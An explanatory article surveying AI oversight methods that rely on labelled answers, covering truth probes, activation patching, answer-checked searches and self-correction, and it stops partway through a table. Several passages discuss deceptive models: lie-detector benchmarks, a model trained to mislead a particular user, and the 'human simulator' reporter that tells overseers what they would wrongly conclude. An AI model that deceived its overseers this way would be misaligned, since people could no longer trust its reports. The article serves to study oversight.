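# Oversight methods that depend on known answers, and what works without them

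## What a label is and where oversight methods use one

Overseeing an AI model means judging whether its output or conduct is acceptable, such as whether an answer is right, a statement is honest, or a program is safe to run. Some methods for helping with this read the numbers inside a model while it works, others train the model to give better answers, and others have models check one another. Many of these methods use labels. A label is a recorded verdict on one example, such as "this answer is correct" or "this statement is a lie". The ground truth is the correct verdict, whether or not anyone has it. The overseer, the person or system doing the judging, most needs help in a target domain where labels are missing.

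### A detector for wrong answers

Suppose a company relies on a language model for answers in a field where no specialist can mark them as right or wrong, and it wants a detector that flags answers that are probably wrong. The standard way to build such a detector starts with a set of marked answers. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used this method on six openly available models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

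They gave a model a trivia question and saved its activations before it began to answer. Activations are the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer while it processes text. A model that has just read "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" holds a vector of several thousand numbers at every layer. The researchers then let the model answer, compared the answer with the key, and recorded 1 for right and 0 for wrong. These labels sorted the saved vectors into two groups. Averaging each group gave μ_true and μ_false, and the difference between the averages, w = μ_true − μ_false, is a direction in the space of activations. A new question with activation h gets the score

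score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A high score predicts a right answer. A small classifier of this kind, which reads a property from a model's activations, is a probe.

A model has dozens of layers, and nobody knows beforehand which one the probe should read. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 marked questions just to make this choice, tried every second or fourth layer, and kept the one with the highest AUROC. AUROC here is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random question the model gets right than to a random one it gets wrong. If two right answers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

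The probe trained on trivia questions also worked on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, and on sums like "What is 5 plus 2?" On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, it stayed near chance no matter how many trivia questions it was trained on. The researchers could see this failure because GSM8K has an answer key. The company in the example has no answer key for its field, so it could not tell whether the probe works there or fails as it did on GSM8K.

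The number of labels is a minor obstacle. About 160 marked questions were enough for a robust probe in that experiment. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) needed fifty to find a similar direction, plus more to pick the layer. Their directions also did not carry over between types of task. The direction for science questions was nearly perpendicular to the one for common misconceptions. The company therefore needs labels from the type of task where it would use the probe, and it doesn't have fifty of those.

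Elicitation means getting a model to give or act on what it already knows or can do. It aims for good answers, whereas a detector flags bad ones. The need for elicitation is clearest with a base model, a language model trained to predict text and not yet trained as an assistant. A base model given the start of a confused forum thread about fractions may well continue the confusion, because that is the likely continuation, even if it could do the sum. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked base models to judge claims as true or false. Accuracy was often no better than guessing, even with a carefully tuned prompt. With correct labels to learn from, a 70-billion-parameter model reached about 92% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The researchers think the model already had the concept of truth, and the labels mostly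 showed it which concept they wanted. If so, something other than labels might be able to show it.

### Three things a label may record

In the trivia experiment, "correct" meant true. Other labels record what the model believes or what the overseer wants, and it is easy to switch between these meanings without noticing.

The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. Suppose a model gives that figure when asked neutrally, then writes in a press statement that the rate was below 5%. A truth label marks the press statement as false. Calling it a lie also requires a label for the model's belief, because a model that sincerely had the figure wrong would be mistaken rather than lying. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test of honesty on this distinction in *The MASK Benchmark*. They pressured a model to misstate a fact, and separately asked about the same fact three times without pressure. If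 the fact had a yes-or-no answer, they added two indirect questions. They recorded "no belief" if the neutral answers disagreed. Otherwise, they counted a statement that contradicted the belief as a lie, whether or not the statement was true.

The two kinds of label gave opposite results. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Measuring honesty with truth labels would have led to the conclusion that larger models were more honest.

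Researchers can't look up what a model believes, so they infer it from behaviour. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the answer its ordinary assistant persona gives consistently, checked with five samples per question. The experiment also drops every question on which that answer differs from the ground truth. This is sensible for testing whether a detector can find knowledge the model certainly has, but it means belief labels exist only where somebody already had truth labels. *Did you lie?* (2026) raises the deeper worry that several different states of belief could produce identical behaviour, in which case no amount of questioning would show which label is correct.

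Most labels for what an overseer wants are comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to turn a base model into an assistant, raters see two responses to a prompt and pick one. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that the resulting data include the prompt, the responses and the choice, but not the reason for the choice. Some preferences aren't represented in the model. Wen and colleagues invented an overseer who prefers any poem containing the word "sun", and their label-free method did no better than chance at predicting which poem this overseer would pick, because only the overseer had that information. Not every recorded choice expresses a preference, either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in ratings of chatbot responses received scores across the entire scale.

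Truth labels also have a weakness because people make them. A probe that has learned to predict what a human marker would conclude fits the labels as well as a probe for truth does. The two probes give different answers only when appearances deceive the marker. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the example of a stolen diamond that a hacked camera still shows as safe.

### Five places where a label can enter

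People may need labels to fit an oversight method, choose its settings, run it on one example, reward a model, or validate the result.

Fitting is the obvious place. The two averages in the trivia probe do not exist until someone has sorted right answers from wrong ones.

The use of labels to choose settings, such as the layer, is easier to overlook. The sign is another such setting, because a method may find a line through the activations with true statements at one end and false ones at the other without showing which end is which. A working alarm also needs a threshold. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues could do without one because AUROC averages over all thresholds, but the company has to decide what score should wake somebody up, and it can learn the rate of false alarms only from answers it knows to be right. Training needs a stopping point, which engineers commonly choose by watching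 accuracy on labeled examples.

A method can also use a label while it runs on a single example. Suppose a researcher takes one question that a model gets wrong, tries a thousand small changes to the model's activations, and keeps a change that makes the answer right. The researcher must already know the right answer to choose which change to keep, and so does not need the search to find it. The result may still be interesting as evidence about how the model works, but the method cannot correct a model on a question nobody can answer.

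Rewards are the fourth place where oversight methods use labels. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, a program compares each of the model's answers with a reference answer and rewards a match. The supervision comes from the reference answers, even though no person looks at the model's individual answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, points out that every new task needs a new target, so automatic scoring does not by itself remove the need for labels.

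Validation is the last use of labels and the hardest to do without them. To measure how often a lie detector is right, we need statements that we already know are lies or not. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that we lack such examples for strategic deception. One of their cases is a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice. The model misleads Alice, but it may be producing a trained response without trying to make her believe anything, so a detector that doesn't flag its answers could be right.

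A method can be free of labels at one of these places and depend on them at another. Contrast-consistent search (2022) gives a model the same question with "Yes" and with "No" appended, and looks for a direction along which the two versions get confident, opposite scores. Fitting that direction takes no labels, so researchers call the method unsupervised. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, but they used labels to choose both the layer, which was the one where the method had performed best on GSM8K, and the sign, which was whichever gave the higher AUROC. Wen and colleagues, who ran the same search as a baseline for their own method, also reported its best layer and better sign, and found that accuracy varied a good deal from layer to layer.

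Using the key to choose the layer matters more than using it to choose the sign. The sign is a yes-or-no choice that a few reliable examples would usually settle, though choosing it on the test data means the reported AUROC can never fall below 0.5. The layer is a choice among dozens, and a practitioner without labels might pick a bad one. Wen and colleagues avoided this kind of dependence in their own method by adjusting the main setting based on how fast the search ran, without looking at any validation data. They still used benchmark keys to measure accuracy, and they expect that people will have to check whether a model interprets written principles as intended. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the test labels they relied on would not exist for real tasks beyond human ability, where a method could fail silently.

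### Four ways for an answer to be missing

"Nobody has the answer" covers several situations, and some are much less serious than others.

An answer that nobody knows beforehand may still be easy to check once someone proposes it. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the 17-million-line proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. No answer key existed, and nobody could have read the proof in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

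They could do so because the proof was a formal one. As Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains, a formal proof is one that somebody, in practice a computer, has checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs and Mathlib is its shared library. The certificate rests on four findings:

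1. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate set of checks that also found no errors. Rubinstein's account of the argument for human readers still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. People knew the proof was right before they could follow it, so work can be beyond human ability and still be verifiable.

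People still have to judge whether the Lean statement matches the intended claim. The mathematics blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 AI-generated results that OpenAI had published with Lean code, around 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem. Experts had already worked out the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's library, but there is no comparable entry for "this model is honest".

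In other cases the answer arrives later, most clearly with forecasts, or is expensive to get, as in expert fields. An overseer in an expert field therefore has only a few labels and must decide how to use them. Fifty labels could fit a probe, or they could give a rough idea of whether a probe fitted in another domain still works in this one. The second use seems better in most cases, because labels from other domains can replace target-domain labels more easily for fitting than for testing.

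The harder questions are those on which no available judge is good enough. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use the example of chess, where engines evaluate positions better than any person who might grade them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, discuss "fuzzy" research tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Averaging over more graders doesn't correct systematic flaws, because it removes scattered errors but leaves shared ones in place. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, classifies research by how it can be checked. Work that experiments or formal methods can test is easier, and the rest is "conceptual" research. Relativity, though deep, would not count as conceptual in this sense, because predictions and mathematics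 could test it.

Finally, a question may have no settled answer. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental-health experts rated AI responses on several factors. Their intraclass correlation for one factor, boundaries, was 0.087, where 1 is full agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Averaging their scores produces a number that matches no expert's judgement, and training a classifier on that average treats a contested view as ground truth. Ideally, a method would give such questions middling scores. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be the case. Every method they tested that worked without labels from the task itself gave about equally confident scores to the political claims and the mathematics.

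## Interventions selected by checking each result against the known answer

A probe shows what a model's activations correlate with. To learn which activations affect the output, researchers change them while the model runs. They usually need the correct answer to score a change, and using the answer for scoring is mostly harmless. Some experiments also use it to keep whichever change happened to work for each question. This method, called oracle selection, can give success rates near 100%.

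### How activation patching works

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another and observes the change in output. The standard version, as Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it, has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
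2. In the corrupted run, it reads "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, it reads "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with the one saved from the clean run.

If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries something that affects the answer. The researcher then repeats the patched run for every other component of interest.

Most patches move the output only part of the way, so researchers need a graded score. Before a model picks its next token (a word or piece of a word), it gives every candidate a raw number called a logit. The usual score starts from the logit difference, LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome), and divides the change that the patch causes by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

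score = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Suppose the three runs give these logits:

| Run | "Paris" | "Rome" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Corrupted | 8 | 11 | −3 |
| Patched | 12 | 9 | 3 |

The score is (3 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.75. The researcher uses the known answer to put "Paris" first in the subtraction. This does little harm, because the model already outputs "Paris" in the clean run and the researcher could have taken the word from there. The researcher also reports a score for every component, not just the one that did best on this sentence.

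Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a patch can raise the score just by damaging the model. If "Paris" stays at 8 and "Rome" drops from 11 to 8, the logit difference rises to 0 and the score to 0.375, although the model is no closer to outputting "Paris". They recommend checking the two logits separately. They also point out that copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted ones into the clean run tests whether the originals were necessary. If a component needs two inputs at once, restoring only one does nothing, but corrupting either one stops it.

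The choice of corrupted run also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods: swapping the landmark for another and adding random noise to the model's representation of it. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, the peak effect in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. Knowing that the answer is "Paris" doesn't help decide which result describes the model more accurately.

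### Thousands of patches on one question

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) used patching to test whether a model's written reasoning contains the solution even when its final answer is wrong. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open models, the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K. Each model answered every question twice. In the source run, it reasoned step by step, and the researchers saved its activations at each token of the reasoning. In the target run, they prompted it to give only the final number.

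They then took the activation from one reasoning token at one layer and inserted it into the target run at the same layer, at the last position of the prompt. The model continued writing from there, and the patch counted as a success if the last number in the output matched the answer key. They repeated this for every reasoning token, at every other layer and the final one. A 150-token solution in a 32-layer model gives roughly 2,400 patches per question.

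"Patch recoverability" is the share of questions on which at least one of these patches succeeds.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Reasoning step by step | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| At least one patch succeeds | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Average patch, worst to best layer | 18.2% to 32.7% | 24.4% to 35.3% |

The last two rows describe the same patches. Someone who picked a random token at Llama's best layer would get the right answer about a third of the time. That is more accurate than having the model answer directly, but far less accurate than letting it write out its reasoning.

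Most of the distance between 33% and 99.5% comes from the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.2, 24 attempts reach 99.5%, and with p = 0.002, 2,400 attempts reach 99.2%. Patches on one question are not independent, since they come from the same piece of reasoning, so the formula gives only a rough estimate of the effect's size. The experiment's breakdown of outputs shows the effect more directly. When Llama's patched output was just a final number, it was right 10.8% of the time, yet recoverability for outputs of this kind was 92.7%. When the output was mostly noise, such as repeated tokens and stray symbols, it ended in the right number only 3.0% of the time, but recoverability was still 29.2%.

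The 99.5% figure supports the claim that for nearly every question, including all but six of those Llama got wrong when reasoning step by step, some activation in the reasoning is enough to lead the model to the right answer. In that sense, the information is present. But the figure doesn't help find the right patch, because the researchers found it by comparing outputs with the answer key. Someone without the key would have a few thousand patched answers and no reason to believe one over another.

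Patches succeeded least often on the questions where help would be most useful. On questions that Llama got wrong when answering step by step, an average of 12.6% of patches succeeded, and the median was 8.1%. Taking the most common answer across all the patches might work if the wrong answers varied widely, but a right answer produced by only 8% of patches could easily lose to a wrong one.

#### The random-vector control

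Any disturbance might change a model's wrong answer to the right one, so Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether the content of the patch mattered. They took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 questions and replaced each with a random vector of the same length. Only 20.7% of the replacements produced the right answer. Vectors that partly resembled the original succeeded more often, at rates of 33.3% for a cosine similarity of 0.25 (where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), 67.0% for 0.5 and 82.5% for 0.75.

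This is good evidence that most successful patches work because of what they contain, but it is weaker support for the 99.5%. The control measures the success rate per patch. The direct comparison would be the share of questions on which at least one random vector succeeds, and that share could be high. A fifth of 65,000 patches is about 13,000 successes, or about 135 per question if they were spread evenly.

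It is also unclear how much of the solution a successful patch contains. After some patches, the model ignored the instruction to give only a number and wrote out full reasoning, and in those cases it was right 62.5% of the time. Patches from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter, and patches from verbs succeeded more often than patches from the numbers in the calculations. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that early tokens carry information that supports reasoning. A more modest reading is that many of these patches switch the model back to working step by step, and it then solves the problem from scratch.

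One part of the experiment comes closer to a usable method. The researchers looked for a single location (a relative position in the reasoning and a layer) that would work for as many questions as possible. When the model had enough room to write, the best location recovered 80% of them. The researchers needed the answers to choose this location, but they could in principle apply it to new questions without knowing their answers. However, Llama gets 84.6% by reasoning step by step, and the patch comes from a run in which the model has already done that reasoning.

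### Back-patching and changing the order of layers

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) ran an earlier search of this kind in *Hopping Too Late*, using two-step questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, then to Yoko Ono. The researchers collected cases where a model answered each step correctly on its own but failed on the combined question. Their explanation was that the model identifies Lennon in its early layers, but sometimes so late that the remaining layers no longer hold the fact about his spouse.

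They tested this with back-patching. They saved an activation from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position, and reran the model from there, so that the activation went through some layers a second time. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer. They counted a question as solved if any pair produced the right answer.

Across six models and two positions in the prompt, between 32% and 66% of the failed questions had such a pair. The questions that the models had originally answered correctly stayed at 100%. This doesn't show that back-patching preserves correct answers, because these questions also counted as correct if any pair worked, so a pair that broke most of them could go unnoticed. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not a practical way to run a model, since only some pairs work, but that it could become one if somebody found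 a way to choose the layers in advance. They expect step-by-step prompting to be far more effective anyway.

Back-patching's successes haven't settled why it works either. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, they could read the final answer from the activations at layer 4.2 on average, but the first intermediate entity only at layer 5.6. A model that worked through the steps in order would show the opposite. They argue that models recall many related facts early and select among them later. Back-patching may therefore help for some reason other than giving the model time to finish the first step.

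Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, searched over whole sequences of layers, separately for each question. Their method, Chain-of-Layers, can skip or repeat a block of layers. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many edits and spends more attempts on the ones that have done well so far. The search ran 200 simulations per question and gave a reward of 1 when the output matched the correct answer, so the known answer guided the whole search as well as the final choice.

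The search found a correct sequence for more than 60% of the questions the models originally got wrong. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model rose from 20.8% to 98.2%. Three other Llama models, some of which started with much higher accuracy, also reached exactly 98.2%. The identical scores suggest that the test or the search set the limit more than the models did. Almost all ARC questions have four options, and fourteen random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 98.2% of the time.

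The results on mathematics are harder to explain by luck, because the model does not choose from a short list of answers. On the hardest level of DART-Math, a set of mathematics problems, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 12.4% to 47.8%. These results suggest that running the layers in a fixed order fails on some problems that the same layers could solve if used differently.

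#### Learning to choose without the answer

In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) trained a system called PoLar to predict which sequence will work. They first ran the answer-checked search on training questions and kept sequences that led to correct answers. They then used these to train a network of about 2 million parameters to predict from a question which blocks of layers to skip, keep or repeat. On a new question, the network makes its prediction before the language model runs, without needing the answer.

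For Llama 3.2 3B, the answer-checked search raised accuracy by 32 to 47 percentage points, depending on difficulty. With a single attempt, the trained selector beat ordinary decoding by 0.8 to 3.5 points. The two experiments used different sets of questions, so one can't subtract the figures, but the search's gains were much larger, and most of them are still unavailable to someone who has to choose an intervention in advance.

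A selector can also do worse than ordinary decoding. DR.LLM, a competing method that learned from the same kind of search but decides layer by layer, matched ordinary decoding on the easiest of five difficulty levels and scored lower on the other four. On the second-hardest level, it scored 18.8%, compared with 27.1% for ordinary decoding.

PoLar's gains carried over to some new material. After training only on DART-Math, it raised the accuracy of another model, Qwen1.5-MoE, from 59.1% to 63.8% on one set of arithmetic word problems and from 41.7% to 46.7% on another. Accuracy also rose on questions from other subjects, including the humanities. This is the most encouraging result for oversight among these searches, because the selector needed no labels from the new subjects to make its choices. But a learned selector still needs known answers for training and validation. PoLar was trained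 on labels in mathematics, and the researchers needed more labels in every new subject to find out that it had worked.

### Stopping when the answer is right

Oracle selection doesn't require access to a model's internals. Around 2023, researchers reported from several experiments that language models could correct their own mistakes when asked to review their work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues pointed out that some of these experiments compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the review as soon as the answer was right. The model could therefore change wrong answers but not right ones, so accuracy could not fall.

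When the review stopped as soon as an answer matched the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Without the key, it fell to 75.1% after one round and 74.7% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the same model's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key, but fell to 38.1% after one round without it. The model had some ability to improve an answer when told to try again, but very little ability to tell when an answer needed another try.

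*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) later showed that training can improve self-correction. It used reinforcement learning on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model. Before training, the model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell by 11.2 points between the first and second attempts. After training, it rose by 4.4 points. The trained model chooses what to revise without an answer key, but its reward during training came from checking its answers, much as PoLar learned from sequences already checked.

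Repeated sampling is the simplest case of this problem. Researchers ask a model the same question N times and report how often at least one answer is right, a figure known as coverage or pass@N. In Li and colleagues' 2026 experiment, ordinary sampling from Llama 3.2 3B was right 32.8% of the time with one answer and had at least one right answer among five 43.8% of the time, averaged over the five difficulty levels. PoLar went from 35.1% with its top-ranked sequence to 51.2% with any of its top five. Comparing 43.8% with 51.2% is fair because both methods get five tries and the same help from the answer key, and the difference suggests that varying the layers finds solutions that sampling misses. But a user without the key gets 35.1%, because gaining the other 16 points requires recognising the right answer among the five.

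More samples widen this gap. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew up to 10,000 answers per mathematics problem from Llama 3 models. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose above 95%, but majority voting and scoring by a separately trained model, the usual ways of choosing an answer without a key, stopped improving after a few hundred samples.

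Coverage does measure a usable ability when checking an answer is easy. If a model writes 10,000 attempted proofs in Lean and one of them compiles, the user can throw the rest away, because the proof checker replaces the answer key. This also applies to back-patching or layer search on any task with a reliable checker. In the target domains where oversight is hardest, no such checker exists. A user there would need some other sign of correctness, such as a probe trained to predict right answers, and would benefit only from the correct answers that sign could identify.

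### Scores that use the model's own output

Researchers who want to understand a model can often drop the answer key altogether. Instead of asking whether a patch brings back the right answer, they can ask how far it moves the model from what it would otherwise have said. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the original model's probability distribution over next tokens and Q is the distribution after the intervention, then

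KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduces ACDC, a method based on this measure. ACDC looks for a circuit, a small part of the model that is enough to produce some behaviour. It works backwards from the output through the connections between components. At each connection, it substitutes the activation from a corrupted prompt and measures how much further the circuit's predictions move from those of the full model. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection.

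One test used sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small usually completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. The pruning step didn't require anyone to say which years were correct. To evaluate the results, however, Conmy and colleagues treated circuits that people had already worked out as the correct answers. They also found that for one task, completing the documentation of a computer program, a task-specific score gave better circuits than KL divergence.

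Unlike the logit difference, KL divergence responds to every change in the output, including ones the researcher doesn't care about, as Heimersheim and Nanda note. For example, it would respond to a patch that only changes whether the model writes "Paris" or "the city of Paris."

Longer outputs bring another complication, and the key can slip back in. The distribution over the second token depends on what the first one was, so a researcher has to decide which text to condition on. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, sets out two options. "Next-token patching" assumes that the model has written the expected answer so far and compares the distributions at each step. "Joint-token patching" compares them over text that the model itself would write. For two tokens it is

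KL(P(t₁)‖Q(t₁)) + E[KL(P(t₂|t₁)‖Q(t₂|t₁))]

where the average E is over first tokens t₁ drawn from the original model. Only the joint version does without an expected answer. It is expensive to compute for long texts, because the number of possible continuations grows with every token, so researchers have to approximate it by sampling. Sun used the next-token version in experiments on addition, where the expected answers were easy to supply.

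Open-ended text may have no correct answer to corrupt. Researchers can then patch activations between two ordinary prompts, neither of which is wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of copying activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" into "The Colosseum is in" to find where a model stores the language of a prompt. Researchers could also patch between a request for a formal letter and a request for a casual one to find which activations move the model's writing from one style towards the other.

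Mehrafarin and colleagues also patch between two intact prompts, and one of their measures doesn't use the answer key. Their "patch effect" is (p − p′) / p′, where p is the probability of the model's original answer before the patch and p′ is the probability after it. A fall from 0.90 to 0.05 gives an effect of 17. A large effect doesn't mean that the patch moved the model towards the right answer. For Llama, the effect was large for every kind of token, but the share of patches that led to a correct answer varied from 13.2% for numbers used in a calculation to 41.8% for verbs.

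A circuit that reproduces a model's behaviour isn't necessarily the only explanation of it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for copying a sequence from five models, varying how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one group of words also worked on the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core was enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Differences between circuits can therefore come from the search, even when the model handles rare and common words in the same way.

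These scores help explain why a model gave an answer, but they don't measure whether the answer is right. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 80% as the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 20%. A circuit that reproduces those probabilities has a perfect KL divergence of 0, and one that gives each city 50% has a divergence of 0.19. A circuit that reverses the probabilities favors the correct answer, Canberra, but has the worst score, 0.83.

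## Probes trained on labelled true and false statements

Unlike KL divergence, a truth probe requires statements labelled true or false, but only during training. An overseer could therefore run a trained probe on questions nobody can answer, but it is hard to know whether its scores still distinguish true statements from false ones there.

### How researchers fit a truth direction

The usual training data are short statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", each with a label y of +1 for true or −1 for false. The researcher runs every statement through the model and saves h, the activations at one layer for the last token, when the model has read the whole sentence. A logistic probe turns h into a probability:

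p(true) = σ(θ · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here θ is a direction with one weight for each number in h, and b is an offset. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, write the training loss for N examples as

(1/N) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(θ · hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

Suppose θ · h + b is 2 for a statement. The statement adds 0.13 to the sum if it is true and 2.13 if it is false. Training adjusts θ and b to make the total small. The last term penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights could otherwise fit chance patterns in the training set.

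The trivia probe described earlier used the difference between two averages, μ_true − μ_false, which needs no optimisation. Marks and Tegmark proposed this method for true and false statements in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) and called it mass-mean probing. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they found it less accurate than logistic regression on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model but about as accurate on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

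These probes detect something the model learned. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. With Llama 3.1 8B's normal weights, all four had an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out statements. With random weights, they scored between 0.50 and 0.58.

#### Using the direction to change answers

Researchers can also push a model's activations along a truth direction while it writes. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, did this with attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They took 5,918 pairs of a question and an answer from TruthfulQA, each with a truth label, and used the labels twice:

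1. To choose the heads, they trained a separate logistic probe on each one with four fifths of the pairs and measured its accuracy on the rest. Many heads were no better than chance, and the best reached 83.3%. They kept the K most accurate.
2. To set the direction for each chosen head, they used either the probe's weights or the difference between the average true and false activations.

As the model generates each token, the method replaces the output x of a chosen head with

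x + ασθ

where θ is the direction, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and α is the strength of the push. Li and colleagues tried a range of values for K and α and kept the ones that worked best, so the benchmark's answers influenced those settings too.

The intervention raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Unlike the searches that pick a patch for each question, it applies the same push to every question, so nobody has to know the answer in advance. However, the test questions came from the same benchmark as the labels, and the gains were smaller on three benchmarks with other kinds of questions.

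### What is true and what a person would conclude

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why even perfectly correct labels might train the wrong probe. They imagine an AI that operates the machinery of a vault to protect a diamond. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. If a thief is going to put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the predictor must represent that somewhere to forecast the footage accurately. The owners want to train a "reporter" that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?", and a truth probe is a very simple reporter of this kind.

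The owners can label only the cases they understand, and two different reporters would fit those labels perfectly. A "direct translator" finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and reports its content. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that. The two give the same answer whenever people can tell what happened, so they have the same training loss, and adding more such cases cannot favour either one. They disagree when the footage looks fine but the diamond is gone. If the people labelling the data make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

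#### Better labels

One possible fix is to label harder cases. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people watching, and then say what really happened. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still give wrong answers if the AI used a trick that depended on some fact about transistors that no person knows.

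AI assistants might teach people such facts, helping them label still more cases. Christiano and colleagues reply that training a predictor may take fewer resources than acquiring the same knowledge through any process that produces explanations. Assistants able to explain everything the predictor knows could then take far more resources to train than the predictor. People might instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, but it may contain nothing they recognise as a diamond, so they couldn't use it to label anything.

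#### Preferring one reporter over the other

If the labels can't separate the two reporters, training could add a penalty that falls more heavily on the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues went through several candidates and looked for a case that would defeat each:

| Penalise a reporter that... | Case in which the human simulator could still win |
|---|---|
| is complex | The predictor is so large that translating its concepts is more complex than imitating a person. |
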